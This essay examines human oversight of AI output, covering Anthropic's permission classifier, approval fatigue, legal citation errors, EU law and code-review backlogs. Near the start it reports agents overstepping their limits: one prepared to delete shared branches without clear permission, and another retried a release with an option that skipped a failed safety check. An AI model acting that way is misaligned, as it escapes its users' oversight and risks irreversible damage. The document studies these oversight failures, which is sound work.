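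In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request). The classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of changes and can erase colleagues' work, though the user had said nothing about overwriting. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

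Anthropic's incident log contains other requests that didn't make clear what the agent was allowed to do. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project. The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another agent was releasing software when a safety check failed, and it tried again with an option that skipped the check. Nobody had told it whether it could do this.

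Under the classifier's strict instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. A quick first stage, which blocks an action when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

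Consent is even harder to trace when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives the task as though it came from a user, so even a step that no person asked for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handover, when the classifier can still detect that an agent chose it. In *Lacey*, the outline similarly looked like a colleague's research once it reached the second law firm.

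Human reviewers who gave the instruction themselves have an advantage over the classifier, because they know what they meant. A programmer who did not set the task and finds the agent's work in the morning can see what the agent did, but may have to ask a colleague whether the agent was supposed to do it.

### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

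One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over without warning in a confusing situation. Elish argues that people are bad at sudden handovers, so training pilots cannot fully fix a system that depends on such handovers.

A later case is less clear-cut. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had designed a job that required a person to watch a car drive itself for hours and be ready to act within seconds.

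Some people blamed for an AI system's error could have prevented it, so they are not in a moral crumple zone. The lawyers in *Lacey*, for example, could have looked up the 27 citations in an afternoon and had full authority to remove any of them. A physician who signs a denial at the end of a process run by others may have much less control.

Fear of blame can also change how people review. The EDPS points out that reviewers may hesitate to override a system in case its recommendation later proves correct. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that the system is wrong. Let *B*ₒ be the blame for wrongly overriding it and *B*ₐ the blame for wrongly accepting its output. A reviewer who wants only to avoid blame will override when

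*p* > *B*ₒ / (*B*ₒ + *B*ₐ).

If wrongly overriding the system and wrongly accepting its output bring equal blame, the reviewer overrides whenever the system is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, the reviewer has to be more than 80% sure that the system is wrong. An organisation can create this imbalance without meaning to, for example by requiring a report only for overrides.

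### Does accountability improve checking?

Blaming the wrong person is unfair, but experiments suggest that holding the right person accountable can make them more careful, depending on what they have to answer for and to whom.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants showed less automation bias when they were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

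In an earlier study of professional pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance (*Automation Bias*, 1998). Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them careful, or they may have felt responsible because they were already careful. The pilots may also have been used to answering for their actions, so that one more instruction changed little.

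*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, helps to explain such differences. People think more carefully when they expect to explain *how* they reached a decision to someone who cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. When they know that opinion, they tend to move towards it. If a case manager is accountable to a supervisor who wants fewer departures from an algorithm, and has to explain each one, the easiest way to satisfy the supervisor is to agree with the algorithm.

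Legal practice offers a test outside the laboratory, because the duty to review is unusually clear. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The lawyer can delete any sentence and can check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists. Courts can punish lawyers who fail to check.

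Invented citations still appear in court filings. Maatman, Noelle and Underwood (2026) describe one case, *Buchanan v. Vuori*, in *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*. Six months after the *Lacey* order, a federal judge in the same state sanctioned a lawyer for AI-generated citations. The lawyer had asked the court to approve a settlement of wage claims. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $250, struck the request and referred the lawyer to the court's committee on professional conduct. The invented citations also delayed the clients' settlement.

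The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It listed about 120 cases worldwide in May 2025, the month of the *Lacey* order, and about 500 by early November. Many involved people who represented themselves and may not have known what a court expected of them, but a substantial share involved lawyers.

These numbers show that some lawyers file invented citations even though they have a clear duty to check, the authority and means to do so, and a personal reason to do it. They don't show that the duty is useless, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers found and removed before filing. Growth in the count may also reflect more use of AI, or more judges and opponents looking for invented cases.

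### Who owns an AI-written pull request?

Programmers are now working out similar rules for themselves. Reviewers can ask a person who wrote a code change why a line is there and expect them to fix it later, but someone who submits a change written by an agent may be unable to do either.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues, in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026), surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78.2% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Participants could select more than one of the conditions they apply before starting a detailed review.

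| Condition for starting a detailed review | Respondents |
|---|---|
| The change passes its automatic tests | 66.5% |
| It has a clear description or purpose | 56.9% |
| There is evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| It includes an explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% |
| The same conditions apply whoever wrote it | 19.2% |

Many reviewers want to know who will be responsible, but more want working code and a clear explanation first. In their written answers, some said AI authorship made little difference when a person they trusted vouched for the change.

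AI authorship did lower respondents' willingness to approve changes without asking questions. When a change claimed to reorganise code without altering what it does and had passed its tests, 52.3% were likely to accept it without further explanation if a human wrote it, compared with 19.7% if AI wrote it. Rahman and colleagues treat this gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

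The survey relies on reviewers' own accounts, and they may describe themselves as stricter than they are. It also can't show whether naming an owner improves the code. The legal cases give reason to doubt it, since every one of those briefs had a named owner. An ownership statement takes a few seconds to write, and an AI system can write it. Some respondents therefore look for signs that are harder to fake, such as whether the submitter can explain the change and answer questions about it.

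Software projects have begun to write such expectations into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and naming someone to approve the output is not enough to meet that requirement. The Act divides the duty between the companies that build these systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and some kinds of policing.

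Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the person overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. That person must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely. When a system identifies people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Because they confirm it separately, neither can assume that someone else has checked.

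Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Even if the software comes with a stop button, only the employer can ensure that caseworkers don't get into trouble for pressing it. Polish job centres that prohibited overrides would have struggled to meet this requirement.

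These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act may not cover VioGén. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that help police assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does, but it applies only to AI systems. The psychologist in charge of VioGén described its formula to AlgorithmWatch as a "simple algorithm", which may be too simple to count as AI. Yet an officer who disagrees with its score is in the same position as someone reviewing a more advanced system.

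Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the restriction by having an employee give token approval to every decision; the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it.

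In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. This can be true even when a human at the bank is involved.

The EDPS goes further, suggesting that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and design its oversight accordingly. It does not present this guidance as legal interpretation. Neither the AI Act nor the data protection rules set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

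## Repeated approvals and falling attention

A reviewer with enough time, a clear view of the work and the authority to reject it can still miss an error that follows a hundred correct outputs. Psychologists have described three effects that help explain this. People notice less the longer they keep watch (the vigilance decrement), miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the rare-target or low-prevalence effect), and stop reading a message that keeps appearing without consequence (habituation).

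### Watching a clock hand for two hours

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more signs of German submarines as their patrols went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes the experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth then ran.

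*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes Mackworth's "Clock Test", a simple task in which participants watched a pointer move around a plain white surface and only had to report when it skipped a step. The pointer moved the same distance every second, except for 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every 100 movements.

Participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break fully restored their performance. Warnings did not help. Some participants had a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone. They knew to expect more skips at that point but did no better. In later experiments by other researchers, at least half of the decline in accuracy usually came within the first 15 minutes.

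It is still unclear why people detect fewer signals the longer they monitor for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research and identifies three possible explanations. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, they may want stronger evidence before they report one, or they may stop looking for a while. False alarms often fall along with correct detections, which fits the second and third explanations better than the first. The distinction matters for review of AI work because a clearer display will not help a reviewer who has stopped looking.

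### Errors too rare to expect

A skip on Mackworth's clock was over within a second, whereas a radiologist can study an image, or a doctor a drafted message, for as long as necessary. Even in this kind of search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first such experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, reducing the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%.

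The usual explanation, set out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find a target learn to give up sooner, inspecting less of the display before deciding it contains none. A deadline has a similar effect, but people who rarely find targets hurry even without one.

The effect also appears in professional work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

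Even within one task, people are more likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at catching an AI system's common mistakes may therefore still miss its unusual ones.

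Some of these misses are slips of the hand. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people searching for rare targets respond too quickly and can often correct the mistake if given the chance. A doctor might get that chance if a message waits a minute before it is sent, but someone who approves a command to delete files usually does not.

Signal detection theory shows why a sensible person might object less often when errors are rare. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are flawed. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where

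*β* = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The table applies this to an imaginary reviewer with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2.

| Share of outputs flawed | Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | The same | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times as high | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally able in all three rows. In the second row, they make the fewest mistakes possible by approving almost everything, but they miss nine out of ten flawed outputs. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a needless objection, they should object as readily as in the first row. That means rejecting about one sound output in six, which is hard to keep doing when nearly every objection turns out to be needless.

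A more reliable AI system can still be better overall, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its flawed outputs. If flawed outputs fall from 500 to 10 in every 1,000 and the share the reviewer misses rises from 7% to 30%, the number that get past the reviewer still drops from 35 to 3. The reviewer contributes less, however, catching 7 flawed outputs instead of 465.

### Prompts that people stop reading

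Security researchers have studied habituation because computers show users so many prompts. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people answered the same pop-up dialog repeatedly. The researchers then changed a text field in the dialog and measured whether people noticed.

*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed the effect over three weeks of ordinary phone use. According to Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), participants installed and evaluated three apps a day for 15 days, and each app displayed a warning about the permissions it requested. Some of the permissions were alarming, such as selling the user's browsing data. By the end, people whose warnings always looked the same heeded them 55% of the time, less often than people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

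The three effects respond differently to rest. For a programmer who has been approving an agent's commands all morning, a lunch break should reverse the vigilance decrement. But dangerous commands are still as rare afterward, so the programmer has no more reason to expect one. Some habituation should also remain, because the prompt looks the same and the effect wears off only partly even overnight.

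An AI system that is usually right creates the conditions for all three effects. Reviewers mostly keep watch through long stretches without an error, the remaining errors are rare, and the approval requests look alike because most are for routine commands. Approval fatigue is probably a mixture of these effects. The name is slightly misleading, because a person can become habituated to a prompt without being tired.

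### One dangerous command among the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on approval prompts in coding work. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

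The testers caught the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reported how often only one of them objected, which is enough to calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

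Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught their usual 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, they would have stopped about 16 of them. So they did worse than usual on the commands that needed a second reviewer.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

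That decline accounts for a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, before they had much chance to tire. They may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from earlier work, or failed to understand the commands. The decline looks like habituation or a loss of vigilance, but it may partly reflect which testers got through 50 prompts, since they may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

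Developers at work may well do better than the testers did. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and approving every prompt was probably the quickest way to finish a paid task. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own unfinished code has a much stronger reason to stop. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't distinguish a few consistently careful people from many who were occasionally lucky, and testers had no chance to learn from a mistake. But one dangerous command may well be more than most developers see in a session of normal work. If so, the rare-target effect should make real review worse than in the experiment.

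Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, as it published the results in an announcement that the classifier would become the default for most of its paying users. It designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so a test with clearly dangerous commands suits the classifier well. The announcement gives no false alarm rates for the experiment, and nobody can calculate the sensitivity of the testers or the classifier without them.

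These objections weaken the comparison with the classifier more than they weaken the finding about people. With 1,053 testers, the result can't be due to chance, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a simulated agent that went beyond what its user had asked for. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of the agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the ones that overreached.

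### Why people reject plans but not commands

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they read the prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, so they do object when the agent asks a different kind of question.

Anthropic treats the contrast as a sign that users click through prompts out of habit. Part of it must have a simpler cause, because most commands are harmless, while a user may reject a harmless plan just because they want a different design. The two requests also differ in how much they tell the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and previews of changes are the most informative, while the most common kind of approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

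Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a command from the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review was a factor in 105 of the paper's 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt told the user too little (some reports fell into both groups).

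Many people stop the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (an instruction typed directly to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

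The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that users still see. It leaves out the sessions in which nobody was asked anything.

Developers who say they review an agent's code carefully also approve some of its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure for the rest was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance.

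Developers who knew about the danger did not review more closely either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem or concern. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems and approve more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

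The survey relies on developers' accounts of their own habits, and its sample does not represent developers in general. Developers who inspected the lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, with little scrutiny. The survey doesn't establish whether inspecting changes makes developers more careful or whether those who are already careful are more likely to inspect them.

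### Do experienced users supervise less?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Anthropic's coding agent changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that users begin by approving each step in advance and, with experience, shift to letting the agent work, watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

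The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. This could mean that they have mostly stopped checking, but the figure is weak evidence on its own, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and most turns probably need no correction.

A stronger reason for doubt is that the interruption rate could rise without anyone paying more attention. Once users switch approvals off, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step, so they can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the software's default settings push beginners towards step-by-step approval.

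Users seem to interrupt mostly to steer the agent. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

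Watching for an agent going in the wrong direction is useful oversight, and may be a better use of a developer's attention than approving 100 routine commands. It works less well for actions that take effect immediately. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible. That is reassuring about the average action, but the irreversible ones matter most, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to plant harmful actions in sessions without approvals and count how often users interrupted in time.

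### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order and displays an alert if it finds a problem such as a recorded allergy or a dangerous drug combination. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue in which doctors become less responsive to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly. It adds that fatigue with one type can spread to others.

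*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports override rates above 90% in some settings. At two large American academic medical centres, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

Many of these overrides are correct because the alerts are wrong or irrelevant. The software may warn about an allergy even though the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* names low specificity as a common reason for overriding: too many alerts concern orders that are clinically fine. The doctor who chose the drug also usually has information about the patient that the software lacks. Forcing doctors to obey every alert would deprive some patients of the right medicine.

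Doctors who get used to overriding alerts can override sound ones as well. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such alerts over three years. Researchers checked 289 of the overrides against patients' records and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped or fluctuated temporarily.

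Prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who had received fewer. Habituation would produce this difference, though the first group may also have treated different patients. If their alerts were overridden more often because they were less relevant, a larger share of those overrides should have been appropriate. The most frequent overriders instead had a somewhat lower share of appropriate overrides than the rest, which is slight evidence against that explanation.

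Permission prompts from a coding agent are worse than drug alerts in one respect. A drug alert appears because the software has found a specific reason for concern, though often a poor one. A permission prompt typically appears because that type of action, such as running a command, requires approval, so it looks the same whether the agent is about to list the files in a folder or delete them.

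## When AI work arrives faster than people can review it

A permission prompt makes an agent wait until the user responds. When people review finished work instead, the agent can keep working. It can open a pull request, start the next task and have several more pull requests ready by the afternoon, however far behind the reviewers are.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day. If *μ* is the number of changes the team can review per day and *λ* is the number that arrive, then in the simplest model of a queue

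average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | Keeps rising | Grows by 2 a day |

Delays build up even before the team reaches its limit, because changes arrive unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday can't save that time for Tuesday, when six changes arrive together. As arrivals approach capacity, the team has less spare time to recover from each busy spell. Going from 8 changes a day to 9.5, a 19% increase, makes the wait four times as long.

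The formula assumes that changes arrive at random around a steady average, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that the team works like a single reviewer who takes changes in order. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a change and that reviewers keep the same pace however long the queue gets. Other assumptions give different numbers but a similar pattern. If every review took the same time, the wait at 9.5 changes a day would be about one day instead of two. If agents submitted their changes in batches, the wait would be longer.

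If a team can review 10 changes a day and 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a day. After four working weeks, 40 changes are waiting, and each new one has four days of work ahead of it. The team can limit how many changes arrive or find more reviewers. Otherwise, it has to spend less time on each change or leave some unread. To stop the backlog growing in an eight-hour day, it would have to cut the average review from 48 minutes to 40, or 17%, or skip two of every 12 changes.

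Skipping changes lowers the catch rate for the work as a whole. If the unread changes are as likely to be flawed as the others, then

overall catch rate = share of changes reviewed × catch rate among reviewed changes.

A team that catches 60% of the flawed changes it reads will catch 50% of all flawed changes if it skips two of every 12 changes at random. If it can choose safer changes to skip, so that the skipped ones are half as likely to be flawed as the rest, it will catch about 55%.

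### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

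Output doubled, but it took ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They estimated that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at the company's April 2026 level of use. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

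For their findings on review, He and colleagues describe how the company's figures changed without trying to isolate the cause, because automated review reached everyone at about the same time and left no comparison group. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

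The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The figures are approximate.

| Human review | Share at the start | Share at the end | Number at the start | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
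| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

About nine times as many changes now went without any human review. The number of changes that people commented on also rose, from 39 to 65. The number of reviewers grew by a similar proportion, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which suggests that each person had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review. Meanwhile, the median reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled.

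A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing to say. In the earlier experiment, the programmers who caught silent defects spent more of their time without typing. He and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers spent on each change, so their data cannot separate careful silent approvals from quick ones. The data also cannot show whether reviewers became less attentive over a long day of approvals, as people do in vigilance experiments.

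Delays grew much as the queue arithmetic predicts. During 2025, the time within which 90% of merged changes were complete rose to about 66 hours, counted from the first saved piece of work. It fell in early 2026 because more changes bypassed the slow queue for human review. For changes that received a human review with comments, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and stayed at around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the rise. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

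Reviewers apparently still gave AI-written changes some scrutiny when they stopped to discuss them. After the target was set, these changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

### What stable revert rates can reveal

The quality measures He and colleagues could count did not clearly worsen. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers treat as roughly flat. The share that were reverts, or changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. Developers who started using AI did not produce a larger share of reverts than before. After merging an AI-written change, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project within a week or two.

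These results suggest that thinner review did not let through a large amount of code that quickly broke the product. If it had, reverts should have jumped, and they didn't. This may be because AI reviewers caught many of the errors that people used to catch, or because many of the human reviews that disappeared had never caught much. The company may also have let its safest changes skip human review.

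The merge rate is the weaker of the two main measures because, like any approval rate, it would go up if reviewers stopped checking.

A revert is better evidence, since somebody found a problem after the change took effect. But a revert happens only if someone traces the problem to that change and decides that undoing it is better than repairing it. A change that crashes a website meets these conditions within minutes. The billing code that ignored refunds in the earlier experiment might overcharge customers for months, and by then other code could depend on it, so the team would probably write a fix instead. Code that works but is needlessly hard to maintain may never be reverted.

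The revert rate can change little even when much of the review is lost. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes have serious defects, and that one in five of the defects that get through review leads to a revert.

| | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Defects that get through | 25 | 35 |
| Reverts | 5 | 7 |
| Reverts per 100 changes | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In this invented example, 40% more defects get through review, but the revert rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. A shift towards safer kinds of work could easily hide that rise.

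The revert share also falls when the volume of pull requests grows faster than the number of reverts. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. The company can reasonably regard this as a lower failure rate per change, but its customers may still see more failures because they experience the total number of faults.

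He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage. Their data support this cautious conclusion. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this because it had generous budgets and many new projects.

### Who reviews agents' changes on GitHub

Across a broader set of public GitHub projects, the trend has gone the other way. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced more than 2.5 million pull requests in 2,860 projects with work from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes.

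Projects also seemed to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, people skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates varied only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that teams focus on the changes they think are riskier, which is a good use of limited time if they judge the risk correctly. But skipping review of tests is a doubtful way to save effort, because a bad test can let through errors in many later changes.

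The improvement is less impressive given who did the reviewing. The next table averages each project's figures over the whole period, including the early months when people left most agents' work unreviewed.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
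| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agent-written changes were independently reviewed, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If that person counts as the author, the agent figure drops to 25.4%. Both definitions are defensible. Someone who typed a short prompt did not write the code and can read it fresh. But if they misunderstood the problem, they will probably accept code that solves the wrong one.

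The same ambiguity explains some alarming figures elsewhere. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found in *On Autopilot?* that 79% of merged changes made by a person together with an AI agent had no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of changes made by people alone. But when a bot account opened the pull request, fewer than 2% of the merged changes lacked human feedback, because comments from the person who had asked for the change counted as outside review.

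Gao and colleagues also found that AI-assisted work from contributors with no earlier code in a project got the least feedback, and that projects merged it in about four hours on average. Some of these apparent newcomers may have been established developers, because the researchers did not link multiple accounts belonging to the same person. The finding would be worrying if they were all strangers. The researchers suggest that the work may also have got little feedback because newcomers use AI mostly for easy tasks.

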